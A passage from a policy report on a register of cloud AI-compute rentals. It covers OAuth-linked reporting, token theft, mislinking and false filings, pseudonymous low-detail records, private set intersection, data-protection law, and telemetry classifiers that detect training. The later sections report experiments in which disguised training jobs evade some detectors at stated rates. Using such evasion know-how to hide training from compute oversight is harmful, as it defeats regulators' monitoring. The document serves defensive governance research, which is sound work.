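| Chip-hours | 9,216 planned | 12,288 planned | 12,288 final |

The register should keep all three versions so an investigator can see who changed the record and when. If the start-up had stopped after 30 hours, the provider would have closed the record at 7,680 chip-hours.

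At the November price of $2.95 an hour, the rental costs about $36,000. By the usual conversion, 1.425 × 10^18 operations per chip-hour before rounding, the chips could have performed

256 × 48 × 1.425 × 10^18 ≈ 1.75 × 10^22 operations.

This is less than a five-hundredth of a run of 10^25 operations. The figure also assumes that the chips worked the whole time. If the start-up's job crashed on Monday night and nobody noticed until morning, the record would look the same. The register should therefore store chip-hours, which the provider knows from its bills, and let readers estimate the operations themselves.

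Jones's register lists individual chips, so a rental record would ideally contain the identifiers of all 256. The provider's software tracks which machines it has assigned, but it may replace a faulty server in the middle of a job, and every replacement would require another update. For short rentals, the chip model and quantity are probably enough if the register also lists how many chips of each model the provider has.

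### How soon the record should arrive

Jones proposes that rentals be reported to the register promptly, for example within seven days of their start. If the end date is not yet known, it should be recorded as unknown and added later. Extensions and early endings should also be reported, though Jones sets no deadline for reporting them.

The seven-day deadline for the start-up's rental would fall on Monday 9 November, five days after the rental ended. The provider could report the start, the extension and the end together and still be on time. A week's delay matters little if the purpose is to know afterwards who could have trained a model. A renter would need about 41,800 H100s to complete a run of 10^25 operations within the seven days, and nobody rents that many by the hour. The delay matters more if the register is also meant to help stop a barred renter, who could finish a smaller job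 and leave before anyone saw the record.

The billing software detects the start of a rental immediately, so it could send the record within the hour at little extra cost. The seven-day limit could then apply to orders that staff enter by hand and to days when the register or the provider's connection to it is down. The same two deadlines could apply to changes.

If a provider goes bankrupt or its software fails, a rental that ended in March may still appear open in December. The register's operator could ask providers to confirm their open records once a month. If nobody confirms a record, the operator should mark it as doubtful rather than close it, because closing it would mean that the renter had given up the chips.

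Some rentals have no clear beginning or end because the renter's software adds and removes machines all day as demand changes. Suppose a company that serves a chatbot holds between 700 and 900 H100s, averages 800, and crosses the threshold of 758 several times a day. Opening a new record at every crossing would fill the register with many short records. The provider could instead keep one record open for that renter and chip model and update it once a day with the highest number of chips held, here 900, and the chip-hours used, here 19,200.

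### When the renter refuses or withdraws

If the renter refuses the request, the authorization server in Hardt's standard returns an "access denied" error to the client. A travel app can stop there, since the traveller can enter the flights by hand. A register of compute rentals has to follow up on a refusal, because otherwise renters with something to hide would refuse.

The law could forbid providers to rent more compute than the threshold to anyone who refuses to record the rental through their own account. This would be simple to enforce, but an honest company could be denied chips because of a fault at the register. Alternatively, the provider could report the rental itself, using the name and registration number in its customer file. The second rule seems better for most renters, because they would gain nothing by refusing. A provider could still turn away a customer who refused without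 giving a reason.

Withdrawing permission can do more damage, because it can happen during a rental. Britain's open banking system, which lets customers give outside companies access to their bank accounts, keeps a separate record of each permission. Under Open Banking's *Account Access Consents v3.1.2*, the company sends the bank a copy of the customer's consent, and can later look it up or delete it. According to Revolut's *Delete an account access consent*, deleting a consent changes its status to rejected if it was still awaiting approval, or to revoked if it had been approved. A rental register should keep a history of these changes, since a renter that withdraws permission two days before a large order may deserve a closer look.

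When a bank customer withdraws consent, the outside company loses access to the account, and nobody else depends on that access. But if the start-up withdrew permission on Tuesday morning, the provider could not record the rental's extension or end, and the register would show 9,216 chip-hours instead of the true 12,288. Withdrawal should therefore stop the provider from opening new records, but it should let the provider complete open records and should never erase past ones.

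The OAuth standards allow this. *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) describes how a client can cancel a token it no longer needs, as a provider might when a customer closes its account. Owners may also withdraw permission by other means, which the paper leaves to each service. It warns that some servers may briefly go on accepting a cancelled token. This could expose private data at a bank, but the register would usually just receive one more accurate record.

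Permissions can also lapse because nobody renews them. TaxCalc's *MTD IT for agents*, a help page for accountants, explains that their permission from HMRC expires after 18 months. On that schedule, a developer with a five-year chip contract would have to renew three times, and one missed reminder could stop the updates. The security guidance by Lodderstedt and colleagues also recommends that refresh tokens expire after a period without use, so a company that rents a large cluster once a year could lose its link between rentals. The provider should have to check that the link still works before accepting an order.

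### Records under the wrong name

Instead of refusing permission, a dishonest renter might get its rentals recorded on somebody else's account, using an attack that Hardt describes. The attacker opens a customer account at a real provider, starts the linking process, then alters the link and sends it to an employee of an innocent company. The employee sees an ordinary request from a familiar provider and approves it. The attacker captures the resulting code and passes it to the provider, which connects the innocent company's register account to the attacker's customer account. The register would then list the chips the attacker rents under the innocent company's name.

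OAuth has two defences against this. The register can refuse to send the code to any web address that the provider did not register in advance. The provider can also tie each code to the browser session that began the process, so a code from the employee's browser does not work in the attacker's. Lodderstedt and colleagues recommend both.

The provider should also compare the name on the register account with the one in its customer file. Hardt's basic OAuth standard lets a client act on an account but does not cover proving whose account it is, so the register would have to return the renter's legal name and registration number along with the token.

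Tokens can also be stolen. A thief with the start-up's token could invent rentals or, more usefully, close a real record early. If the thief closed the 256-chip record after two hours, it would show 512 chip-hours instead of 12,288. The best protection is to tie each token to a secret key on the provider's servers, so that a copied token is useless without the key. Lodderstedt and colleagues recommend this, but note that it fails if the attacker obtains the key too. An intruder who controlled a large provider's billing system could alter the records of thousands of renters.

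Revoking tokens would limit the damage only after somebody had noticed the theft. HMRC also makes software send extra data that help to show each filing is genuine. HMRC directions that took effect in October 2023 made this a legal requirement for VAT and income tax filings. The register could require similar data and hold back any entry that came from an unfamiliar system. It would also have to keep up with new attacks. The current security guidance dates from January 2025, and *Updates to OAuth 2.0 Security Best Current Practice* (Würtele, Hosseyni and colleagues, 2025), a draft, already proposes additions to cover threats that researchers discovered afterwards.

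Even with perfectly secure tokens, a provider could file false records itself. If it wanted to train a model in secret on 3,000 of its own chips, it could record them as rented to a customer. Jones guards against the equivalent fraud in sales by requiring the buyer to confirm each sale. Delegated access is more convenient but weakens this safeguard, because a renter that gives permission in advance doesn't confirm later rentals. The register could partly restore the safeguard by notifying the renter of every new record and allowing, say, two weeks for objections. For an order of several thousand chips, where the contract is worth millions of dollars, it could ask the renter to confirm the record individually with one click.

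### One company with several accounts

A renter could open two accounts and give a different one to each provider. If each account held 500 H100s, neither would pass the 12 million TPP threshold, although together they would hold 15.8 million.

People also end up with duplicate accounts for innocent reasons. Some Companies House users had one account for filing documents and another for its search and update service. Before it moved the filing accounts to a new sign-in system in October 2025, Companies House asked these users to use the same email address for both. A shared address can link one person's two accounts, but a company has many addresses and can create another in a minute, so this method may miss some of its accounts.

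The register should allow one account per company registration number and let several employees sign in to it. A company could still get another account by creating a second company. Subsidiaries have their own numbers and often good reasons for separate accounts, so each account should also name the ultimate parent, which the identity check has to establish anyway. The register can then add up the chips rented by the whole group.

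### Control of the account and control of the chips

When somebody signs in and approves a provider's request, the register records that a person with the right password agreed, but not who runs the company or who will use the chips. The authentication code at Companies House has the same limit, because anyone with the code and a user account can file for the company, even a former bookkeeper.

The register could narrow this gap by requiring a named officer to approve each link, recording the officer's name with the permission, and requiring a new approval when that officer leaves. It could also require a physical security key for approvals, so that a stolen password or a software agent with access to the company's email would not be enough to approve a link.

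None of this would have exposed the Shanghai engineers in the earlier example, because the start-up whose passwords they used really was the renter. The register could list the end user in a separate field, so that readers don't mistake the renter for the end user, and note whether the entry rests on the renter's own declaration or on verified evidence.

### Reporting without the renter's permission

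The register could avoid the linking process by having providers report directly. OAuth also supports this, since Hardt's standard includes a method that lets a client use only its own credentials for access it has arranged in advance. HMRC uses this method for services that don't involve sensitive personal data. According to HMRC's *Application-restricted endpoints*, the software gets a token that lasts four hours, and no taxpayer has to approve anything.

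Researchers have also proposed direct reporting for AI compute. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests data centre usage reports as a next step for national rules based on compute. The 2024 US proposal described earlier would also have required providers, not their customers, to report large training runs.

A third possibility is for renters to declare their own rentals, much as the EU requires developers to notify the Commission of large models.

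| Method | Who files | What connects the record to the renter | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegated access | Provider, with the renter's permission | The renter's own sign-in at the register | The renter can refuse or withdraw |
| Direct reporting | Provider, with its own credentials | The provider's customer file | Providers may identify one renter in different ways |
| Declaration | Renter | The renter's own account | A renter with something to hide has to report itself |

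Declarations are the weakest basis for a register. They would also be tedious for hourly rentals, since the start-up would have had to file three times in two days for a $36,000 order. They work better for facts that only the renter has, such as how much compute went into a particular model. According to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *What role can compute play in AI governance*, the 2024 report *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* proposed reporting of training compute alongside an international chip register.

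Direct reporting is stronger because the renter can't block it, but its records are harder to match. If one provider files a rental under a company's trading name and another files under its subsidiary's name, the register may count one large renter as two small ones. The register can also merge two companies that share a name, such as Megaspeed and the Thai company with the same alias. With delegated access, both providers write to the same account number, so nobody has to compare names. The renter can also see what providers have filed about it and object to mistakes.

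The two methods work best together. The law would require the provider to use its own credentials to report every rental above the threshold, whether or not the renter agreed. The renter's sign-in would supply the account number. If the renter refused to sign in, the report would identify it by the details in the provider's customer file, marked as unconfirmed. A renter that used five providers would approve five requests, which would probably take a few minutes each.

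Companies House accepts reports about a company from outsiders as well as filings on the company's behalf. Businesses with duties under money-laundering law, such as banks, can report that a company's listed controllers don't match what they have found. They need a special permission, which Companies House grants to them rather than to the company. A rental register could similarly let providers send warnings, for example when they suspect from a renter's logins that another organisation is using the chips.

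All three methods require at least one party to be willing to file. A token lets a provider write a record, but OAuth has no way to detect a missing one. If the provider and the start-up had agreed not to register the 256 chips, the start-up's account would have shown only its original 600. Finding the rest would have required outside evidence, such as invoices or the provider's stock of chips.

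## Logging lower-risk rentals with less detail about the renter

A full rental record names the renter. This is unnecessary when a laboratory rents a hundred chips for a week, so Jones suggests an exception for lower-risk rentals. The register would still record the rental and keep some metadata for later investigation, but it might leave out full details of the renter. This low-detail record would omit the renter's identity but contain a reference that leads to it.

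### The retailer's order number

Jones models the exception on a rule for selling chips. People also buy high-end GPUs to play video games, render video or mine cryptocurrency, and tracking every such purchase would create paperwork for shops and privacy risks for customers. When a shop sold a chip to a low-risk buyer, the register would keep the shop's order number and stop tracking the chip. If the chip later turned up at an organisation training high-risk models, investigators could use its identifier to find the order number and ask the shop who bought it. Jones also wants large retailers audited to check that their low-risk sales are genuine.

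Tracing an order from a chip's identifier works less well for rentals. If a sold chip turns up in the wrong place, investigators can use its identifier to find the order. But a rented chip stays in its rack and may serve hundreds of customers in a year. Investigators will more often start with a suspicious company or a dangerous model than with a chip, and have to work out which of thousands of order numbers matters. A low-detail record therefore has to include facts they can search by, such as dates and chip-hours.

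### Three levels of recording

The table illustrates one possible design. The upper limit is the combined rule suggested earlier, and the lower limit is a tenth of it. A renter moves up a level by passing either the chip limit or the chip-hour limit. The pseudonym is a code that stands for the renter.

| | No record | Low-detail record | Full record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips held at once | Up to 1.2 million TPP (about 76 H100s) | Up to 12 million TPP (about 758 H100s) | More |
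| H100-equivalent chip-hours in 90 days | Up to 70,000 | Up to 700,000 | More |
| What the register receives | Only the provider's totals, by chip model and region | Provider, data centre, chips, start, end, chip-hours, country of the renter's ultimate parent, reference number, pseudonym | The same facts, with the renter's name, account number and ultimate parent |
| Who holds the identity | Provider, in its ordinary customer file | Provider | Provider and register |
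| How long they keep it | As long as billing and tax rules require | Three years after the rental ends | Seven years after the rental ends |

The totals in the first column resemble those Heim and Egan propose collecting, with US officials asking providers every six months how much compute they had contracted to each region. A sudden rise in small rentals from one country could mean that developers there were splitting up large jobs, or sending small jobs abroad to free their own chips for training. Officials could notice such a rise without seeing any customer's name.

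Suppose a biotechnology start-up in Lyon rents 128 H100s for ten days to train a model of protein structures. The rental totals 30,720 chip-hours and costs about $90,600 at the November price. In that time the chips could perform about 4.4 × 10^22 operations, less than 1/200 of a training run of 10^25 operations. Their combined TPP is about 2 million, so the provider files a low-detail record.

| At the register | Only in the provider's file |
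|---|---|
| Provider's account number and data centre | Start-up's legal name and registration number |
| 128 H100s, 2 November 2026 to 12 November 2026 | Name and contact details of the person who signed |
| 30,720 chip-hours | Invoices and means of payment |
| Ultimate parent in France | Signed declaration of the start-up's owners |
| Reference number and pseudonym | The same reference number, next to the start-up's name |

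The register deletes the record on 12 November 2029. The provider has to keep its own file until then so that the reference number still leads to a file. If the provider goes out of business, it should leave an encrypted copy of the file with a custodian.

The record still includes the parent company's country because the US export limit of 12 million TPP applies to the total a data centre supplies to all companies from the listed countries. Six rentals of this size to six different Chinese-owned companies would together exceed the limit, even though each would need only a low-detail record.

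### Adding up rentals without names

If a register's records don't show whether two small rentals share a renter, nobody can work out that renter's total. In one quarter, the register might receive 23 records like the start-up's, totalling 706,560 chip-hours. The level of detail is right if 23 different laboratories rented the chips. But if one company rented them all from several providers, it has passed the limit for a full record without being detected.

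How much the register can add up depends on how its records refer to the renter.

| Reference to the renter | What somebody can add up | Main privacy risk |
|---|---|---|
| Order number held by the provider | The provider can total its own customer's rentals; the register can't total any | The provider leaks its customer file |
| Pseudonym used at one provider | The register can total a renter's rentals at that provider | Someone who identifies one record can follow the renter at that provider |
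| Pseudonym shared by all providers | The register can total all of a renter's rentals | Someone who identifies one record can follow the renter everywhere |
| Cryptographic matching | Providers can find customers they share | Competing providers learn about each other's customers |

If the register identifies rentals only by order number, the people running it have to rely on each provider to notice when a customer passes the limit. If each provider instead gives every customer a lasting pseudonym, they can check that provider's totals for each customer, but a renter who uses five providers still appears as five renters.

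A shared pseudonym solves this but reveals more about the renter. Suppose the Lyon start-up announces that it trained its model on 128 H100s in early November. A rival who can read the register finds the one record that fits, notes the pseudonym and can then see when the start-up rents again and how much. Changing the pseudonyms once a year would limit this tracking, although the old and new ones would have to overlap for 90 days so that the register could keep its running total. The operator could also hide the pseudonyms from outside readers, even if it lets them see other data.

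### Why hashing a name doesn't hide it

Providers could produce a shared pseudonym by hashing the renter's name. A hash function turns any text into a fixed-length string, and nobody can calculate the text from the string. The same name always gives the same string, so two providers would produce the same pseudonym without consulting each other.

Hashing a renter's name doesn't hide it, because company names aren't secret. An attacker can download a list of companies, hash every name and look for the results in the register. An ordinary laptop computes millions of hashes a second, so a list of five million companies takes seconds. Registration numbers can be recovered the same way. A French company's number has nine digits, so there are at most a billion to try, and a laptop can hash them all within minutes. Hashing names also makes it hard to match records of the same company, since "Ltd"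 and "Limited" produce completely different strings.

Adding secret random text to each name before hashing would stop the guessing. But codes from different providers would match only if all the providers added the same text, which one dishonest employee at any of them could reveal.

### Matching with secret keys

Heim and Egan suggest private set intersection, a method that lets two organisations find the entries their lists share without showing each other the rest. They would use it for customers approaching the compute threshold, so that a provider would learn only whether such a customer was also using a lot of compute elsewhere. One common version works like this:

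1. Providers A and B each turn their customers' registration numbers into large numbers with the same hash function. Call the result for customer x H(x).
2. Each provider chooses a secret exponent, a or b.
3. A sends B the value H(x)^a for each of its customers, and B sends A the value H(y)^b for each of its own.
4. Each provider raises the values it received to its own secret power and returns them in the same order.
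5. If x and y are the same company, both calculations give H(x)^(ab), and the providers have found a shared customer.

The providers do this arithmetic in a mathematical group where working out a from H(x)^a would take an impractical amount of computing. Neither provider can test guesses alone, because every test needs both secrets. But A can cheat by listing companies it doesn't serve to find out whether B serves them. The basic method shows only that two providers share a customer, so they need a further step to add up the chip-hours. Twenty providers would need 190 pairwise comparisons. Heim and Egan note that one-way reports to the government could ease the antitrust problem with competitors sharing information.

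The same arithmetic can produce a shared pseudonym with less contact between competitors. An independent code office would hold one secret exponent, k. The provider raises H(x) to a random power r, which hides the registration number from the office, and sends the result there. The office raises it to the power k and sends it back. The provider then removes r, which leaves H(x)^k as the renter's pseudonym without revealing k. The office can also limit the number of requests, so that no provider can try every company in France.

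This is probably the best option for a register that has to add up small rentals. It still works only if the office is kept separate from the register, because an office that could read the records could compute every company's code and identify all the renters. Providers should also use the ultimate parent's registration number, so that all subsidiaries of a group receive the same code.

### Evidence from reports on cash

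Financial rules already match the amount of checking to the risk. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets international standards against money laundering, changed its standards in February 2025 to make this clearer. FATF (2025) distinguishes lower-risk cases, where banks may simplify their checks, from low-risk cases, where countries may grant exemptions. Its later guidance lists tiered customer checks as one tool, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *FATF updates guidance paper on anti money laundering and terrorist financing measures* (2025). Under a typical tiered system, a customer opens a basic account with few documents and supplies more documents as they use the account more.

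The best evidence of what happens without such tiers comes from cash reporting in the United States. Banks, casinos and similar businesses must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, with the customer's name, address and taxpayer number. *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), found that businesses filed about 167 million of these reports in the fiscal years 2014 to 2023. Law enforcement agencies accessed only about 5.4% of them through the main government portal in that time. This figure is an imprecise measure of use, because investigators can read some details in search results without opening a report, and can also download up to 5,000 reports at once without reading them. Some agencies also use copies on their own systems, but even counting those, GAO found that agencies had accessed less than 3% of the ten years'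 reports during 2023.

The government set the $10,000 limit in 1972 and has never adjusted it for inflation. An adjusted limit would have been about $72,880 in 2023 and would have cut the number of reports by at least 90% in every year since 2014. An earlier GAO report found that doubling the limits would have cut cash reports by 65% in 2018, but reports of suspicious activity by only 21%. GAO's *Money Laundering* (1994) had already warned that the number of cash reports made analysis difficult, expensive and slow.

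A register that named every small renter would probably have the same problem, because most of the names would never be read. The cash reports also suggest that size alone is a poor basis for choosing which names to collect. In 2023, agencies accessed just over 3.4% of the reports above $50,000 and about 2.2% of those below. The type of business mattered more. Agencies accessed 9.8% of recent reports from money services businesses, such as companies that transfer money or cash cheques, but 2.7% of those from banks and credit unions. A rental register could similarly require full records from higher-risk renters, such as resellers and newly formed companies with unclear funding, even when their rentals are small.

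Agencies consult reports less as they age. GAO found that agencies had accessed 5.7% of reports within three years of filing, 6.6% within five and 7.6% within nine. The figures cover different filing years, but they suggest that keeping low-detail records for three years would preserve most of their value. Keeping full records for seven years allows for large models that stay in use longer.

Three bank representatives told GAO that they collect personal details for cash transactions well below $10,000, in case a customer's total for the day passes that limit. Compute providers would similarly have to collect identifying details for lower-risk rentals, because they need the renter's registration number to obtain a shared pseudonym. A low-detail record therefore keeps the renter's name out of the register, but the renter still has to go through an identity check.

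In 2026, US financial policy has mostly moved towards requiring less detail on small transactions. The Treasury is considering higher reporting thresholds and may take into account how long a bank has known its customer, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026). In November, the Treasury's financial crime agency, FinCEN, and the Federal Reserve withdrew a plan to lower the record-keeping threshold for some cross-border transfers from $3,000 to $250, according to EconoTimes' *FinCEN and Fed Withdraw $250 Cross-Border Transfer Proposal* (2026). Compute providers could likewise ask less of customers they have served for years, though a long relationship doesn't protect against a stolen account or a new owner.

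FinCEN has asked for more detail where it sees a particular risk. PolicyRisk describes an order that took effect in March 2026 for money services businesses in parts of the southwestern border region. The businesses had to report cash transactions of $1,000 or more and verify customers' identities, and couldn't just mark someone as a "known customer". In September, *FinCEN Expands Reporting Rules for $1,000 Cash Transactions* (Blankenship, 2026) reported that the agency was requiring such reports from certain businesses in Texas and New Mexico. A compute register could also require more detail where risk is higher, for a limited time. If officials found several disguised renters at data centres in one country, they could require full records for six months on every rental there above the lower limit.

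### Privacy, small companies and investigators

Most of the privacy groups and think tanks that GAO interviewed opposed collecting personal information for cash reports. They objected that most of the transactions are legal, that thieves might steal the data and that some people avoid banks to protect their privacy. Two representatives feared the reports could grow into a vast surveillance database. A compute register would hold fewer names, but its records could be commercially sensitive. For example, a competitor that saw a start-up double its rentals could guess that a new model was coming.

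Reporting can also make honest customers look suspicious. Banks told GAO that some people cancel a large cash transaction or split it into smaller ones because they dislike giving their details. Splitting it to avoid a report can be a crime, and the bank then has to report the customer's behaviour as suspicious, with more personal information than the original report would have contained. A laboratory might likewise rent 70 chips instead of 80 to stay out of the register. A provider shouldn't treat that alone as evidence of evasion.

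For small companies, the main concern is cost. Heim and colleagues warn that new duties on providers and customers could keep smaller companies out of the market and strengthen the largest cloud providers. They suggest applying AI safety rules only to customers who use large amounts of compute, and say that spot checks may be enough for less risky activities. FinCEN's estimates imply that filing a cash report costs about $3.40, while some banks told GAO it costs them between $10 and $81. Even $81 would add less than 0.1% to the Lyon start-up's bill, but it would more than double the price of renting one H100 overnight, which is a good reason to have a level that requires no record.

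In GAO's survey, an estimated 91% of law enforcement agencies considered the cash reports important to investigations or prosecutions, and 76% thought that a higher limit would harm their ability to fight crime. Agencies mainly use the reports as a database that they can search by name, and 47% do so as standard practice in every investigation. They couldn't search low-detail records by name. If the records identified renters only by order number, an investigator who suspected the Lyon start-up would have to ask every provider whether it was a customer. If the records used a shared pseudonym, the code office could compute the start-up's code for the investigator to search.

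The survey also suggests that investigators could manage with less information. An estimated 90% of agencies could have used suspicious activity reports instead of cash reports, and 64% could have done so about as efficiently. When a low-detail record leaves out a renter's name, the provider still has it, so the omission usually just delays the investigator. The delay is most serious when a barred company is still using the chips, because a ten-day rental may end before a court responds to a request for the name.

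### Data-protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects information about people, and generally not about companies. It therefore doesn't cover the Lyon start-up's name and registration number, but the names of its directors, owners and contact person are personal data. If a researcher rents the chips in their own name, the whole record is personal data.

Several of the GDPR's principles bear directly on the design:

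- The provider needs a legal basis for sending the data, which would normally be a law requiring it to report.
- Officials who collect records to find large training runs may not freely use them for unrelated purposes, such as checking a researcher's taxes.
- The register may hold only the data it needs, which favours a pseudonym when a name isn't necessary.
- It may keep personal data only as long as the purpose requires, so it needs a deletion date.
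- It has to keep the data accurate and secure.

A record can still be personal data after a code replaces the renter's name. In September 2025 the EU's highest court held that coded data can be personal for an organisation that has the key but not for a recipient with no realistic way to identify anyone. A register operator with the legal power to demand the name from the provider probably can identify the renter, so it should treat individuals' low-detail records as personal data.

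Sending records abroad is also legally difficult. Heim and colleagues point out that the same court has struck down two agreements on transferring personal data to the United States because they didn't protect Europeans' privacy well enough. They suggest that providers could report on a customer to the government of the allied country where the customer is based, which could then share some information with the US government. For example, an American provider would report on the Lyon start-up to a French authority.

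### Revealing the name and moving to a full record

Heim and colleagues would let regulators see general usage data on request, while providers kept more detailed information confidential unless enforcement or legal proceedings required it. Under this approach, an investigator who wants the name behind a low-detail record might have to apply to a court or to an independent official who can refuse. The application would specify the records, the suspected offence or serious harm, and why the investigator needs the name. If the request is approved, the provider would supply the name and the register would log the disclosure. The renter should learn of the disclosure once telling them would no longer endanger the investigation. In an emergency, a senior official could approve the request at once and a court could review it within, say, 48 hours.

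Suppose that in 2028 somebody anonymously publishes a model that helps people design toxins, and experts conclude that its maker trained it in November 2026 with about 4 × 10^22 operations. The register has 60 matching low-detail records, including the Lyon start-up's. Revealing all 60 names would expose at least 59 innocent renters. The court could first have the providers report which of the 60 customers had rented one closely connected cluster, and then order the providers to name only those customers. The search could also miss the culprit, because 60 H100s could do the same training in 20 days without passing the lower limit.

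A renter should move to full recording, without a court's approval, in any of these cases:

- Its rentals from all providers together pass the upper limit.
- The renter, its parent or one of its owners appears on a sanctions or export list.
- A company from a listed country buys control of it.
- It rents the chips on to other customers.
- The provider can no longer confirm who it is.

If the total for a pseudonym passed the upper limit, the register would notify every provider that had used the pseudonym in the previous 90 days. Each provider would replace its low-detail records from that period with full ones and keep older records under the pseudonym until their deletion date. If the renter then stayed below the limit for a year, providers could again record its new rentals in low detail. The renter should also be able to contest the switch to full records, since one mistyped registration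 number could add another company's chips to its total.

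## Connecting separate rentals to one training run

A rental record shows who could use which chips and when, but not what ran on them. A company that rents 3,250 H100s for 90 days could train one model with 10^25 operations, train ten smaller models, serve a chatbot or leave half the chips idle, and its record would look the same. Heim and colleagues describe a rental as a compute budget that the customer can divide among jobs. The record therefore gives an upper limit on the size of any one training run.

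A single run can also draw on several rentals. To connect them, the register's operator needs four more facts:

- **Common control.** The same company, or companies with the same ultimate parent, rented the chips.
- **Timing.** The rentals overlap, or one starts soon after another ends. A developer can save a half-trained model and continue training it elsewhere.
- **Network links.** The groups of chips exchange data with one another.
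- **Type of workload.** The chips are training a model and not, for example, serving one to users.

The identity check and the rental records supply the first two. The other two have to come from the provider, because nobody else outside the renter's organisation can observe the machines running.

### What providers can already see

Heim and colleagues reviewed the privacy policies of large and small providers and interviewed six of them between October 2023 and February 2024. The table shows what they found.

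| Data | What it indicates | Do providers have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Chips ordered and hours billed | Whether a large run was possible, and its maximum size | Yes, for billing |
| Power use | How hard the chips work, and whether the load is steady | Yes, for maintenance |
| Traffic between servers | Whether the machines work on one job | Yes, for maintenance |
| Traffic in and out of the data centre | Whether the job serves outside users or works with another site | Yes, and some charge for it |
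| Activity of each chip's arithmetic units and memory | How much arithmetic the chips actually do | Some do |
| Code, training data and model settings | What the customer is making | No |

Heim and colleagues expected a large training run to occupy tens of thousands of chips at a fairly constant load, with regular patterns of traffic between servers and little traffic to the internet. A chatbot service, by contrast, has to exchange data with its users all day. The number format is a poorer clue, because training does not necessarily need more precise numbers than serving does. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, point out that Inflection AI had already trained a large model with 8-bit numbers by 2023.

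To apply the method, a provider first lists the clusters it rents out that could train a very large model efficiently. It records examples of different workloads on each, then sets thresholds or trains a classifier to tell them apart. When a customer rents such a cluster, the provider checks the customer's identity, asks what the cluster is for and compares the answer with the classifier's result. Staff investigate if the two don't match or the classifier's result is inconclusive.

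The same data give two estimates of the amount of compute. The theoretical estimate converts chip-hours to operations in the usual way, using an assumed utilisation. The empirical estimate uses measurements, such as each chip's count of the instructions it has carried out. Suppose a customer rents 758 H100s for 39 days. At the assumed 40% utilisation, the chips could perform about 10^24 operations. If the counters show that utilisation averaged 25%, the estimate falls to 6.3 × 10^23. Both figures are upper limits, since some of the arithmetic may have gone to failed attempts or other jobs.

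Power readings are a weak substitute for the counters. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) reports tests on Nvidia's A100 in which a customer could hide extra work equal to at least 41% of the machine's declared capacity without raising total energy above what honest work might use.

### Where the method fails

The classifiers with 95% accuracy mentioned earlier learned mostly from workloads that researchers had produced themselves, on a few kinds of hardware. Real customers' workloads vary more. Even a 5% error rate may be too high, because a provider that classified 400 innocent customers would wrongly report 20 of them to the government.

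The signs of training also change as developers adopt new methods. Reinforcement learning, for example, already fits the description above less well than ordinary training does. Providers would have to collect new examples regularly and retrain their classifiers.

Some customers may disguise their work. Heim and colleagues expected this to waste compute, which matters when a run costs tens of millions of dollars, but in 2024 they had no measurements of how much was wasted. They also warned that a provider and a developer that belong to the same company share an interest in a false report.

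Finally, each provider sees only its own machines. Ansari notes that classifiers become less accurate when a developer spreads training over several providers.

### Experiments in 2026

Several experiments have since tested classifiers against deliberate disguise. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, ran 1,404 jobs on nine models of Nvidia GPU, from a laptop chip to the B200. Once a second, they read nine measurements that the chips already report, including power, temperature and memory in use. Their classifier separated training from all other work with 98.2% accuracy, without access to anyone's code or data.

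It wrongly flagged about 3% of the 30-second periods that contained no training. A ten-day rental has 28,800 such periods, so an innocent customer could set off around 880 alarms if the errors were evenly spread. A provider would therefore have to judge the rental as a whole.

In 421 of the jobs, the researchers disguised training as something else. They tested the classifier on each kind of disguise after training it only on the others. Accuracy averaged 92.2% across all disguises. It was between 43% and 87% for the hardest ones, whose designers knew how an earlier version of the classifier worked. For disguises designed without that knowledge, it averaged 95.2%. Disguised training on several GPUs was easier to recognise, at 99.6% or better, because the chips have to communicate. That is encouraging for a register, since large runs always use many chips.

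These results depend on trustworthy measurements. In an ordinary rental, the provider controls the underlying system and can take readings from the chips itself. But some customers rent bare machines and control all the software on them, so they could falsify the readings. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Saleh K., 2026) found that the timing of calculations and memory access can still indicate how heavily a GPU is working, even when neither the GPU nor its host computer can be trusted.

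A sensor outside the machine avoids the problem. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of one H200 GPU. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other workloads. Their classifier distinguished training, serving and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for language models that were not in its training data. The clearest sign of training was the chip updating the model's weights, which never happens when a finished model answers questions.

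Gargiulo and Kulp then recorded 680 disguised training jobs of four kinds. The classifier caught at least 99% of three kinds without having been trained on them, and 48% to 88% of the fourth. Adding a rule that detects the update raised the share caught of the fourth kind to at least 98%. The disguises slowed training by 28% to 69%, which supports Heim and colleagues' expectation that hiding training is expensive.

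Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, taught a detector to recognize the operator's declared work and flag everything else, whereas the previous two studies taught a classifier to recognize training. The test used 23.4 hours of recordings from one H200 running a small model. The detector found all 188 bursts of training hidden among declared work, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

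This approach suits a system in which renters declare their purpose, but it depends on a complete recording of the declared work and nothing else. If the recording leaves something out, the detector may raise constant false alarms, which at least reveal the mistake. If the operator trains a model while inspectors make the recording, the detector can miss later training without any sign of a problem. Inspectors would also need a recording for each declared workload and a probe on each chip they monitor.

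One power meter for a whole building would be cheaper. In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate together and then exchange results about once a second, so the building's power use rises and falls in a rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a method for tracking that rhythm as it speeds up and slows down. On simulated data from a meter that takes two readings a second, the method detected at least 96% of undisguised runs, with false alarms in 1% of cases.

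Only one of eight disguises worked against the method. At its strongest, the disguise hid up to 73% of five-minute observations, but the method still caught at least 87% of such runs over a full day. In small training tests, disguised runs also needed 93% to 267% more compute to reach the same result. However, the meter responds to any load with a similar rhythm, and nobody has yet tried the method on a real data centre.

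The largest real machine in these experiments had eight GPUs, while a training run of 10^25 operations uses thousands of GPUs for months. For now, a classifier's result is a good reason to question a renter, but penalties should rest on stronger evidence.

### Adding up one customer's workloads

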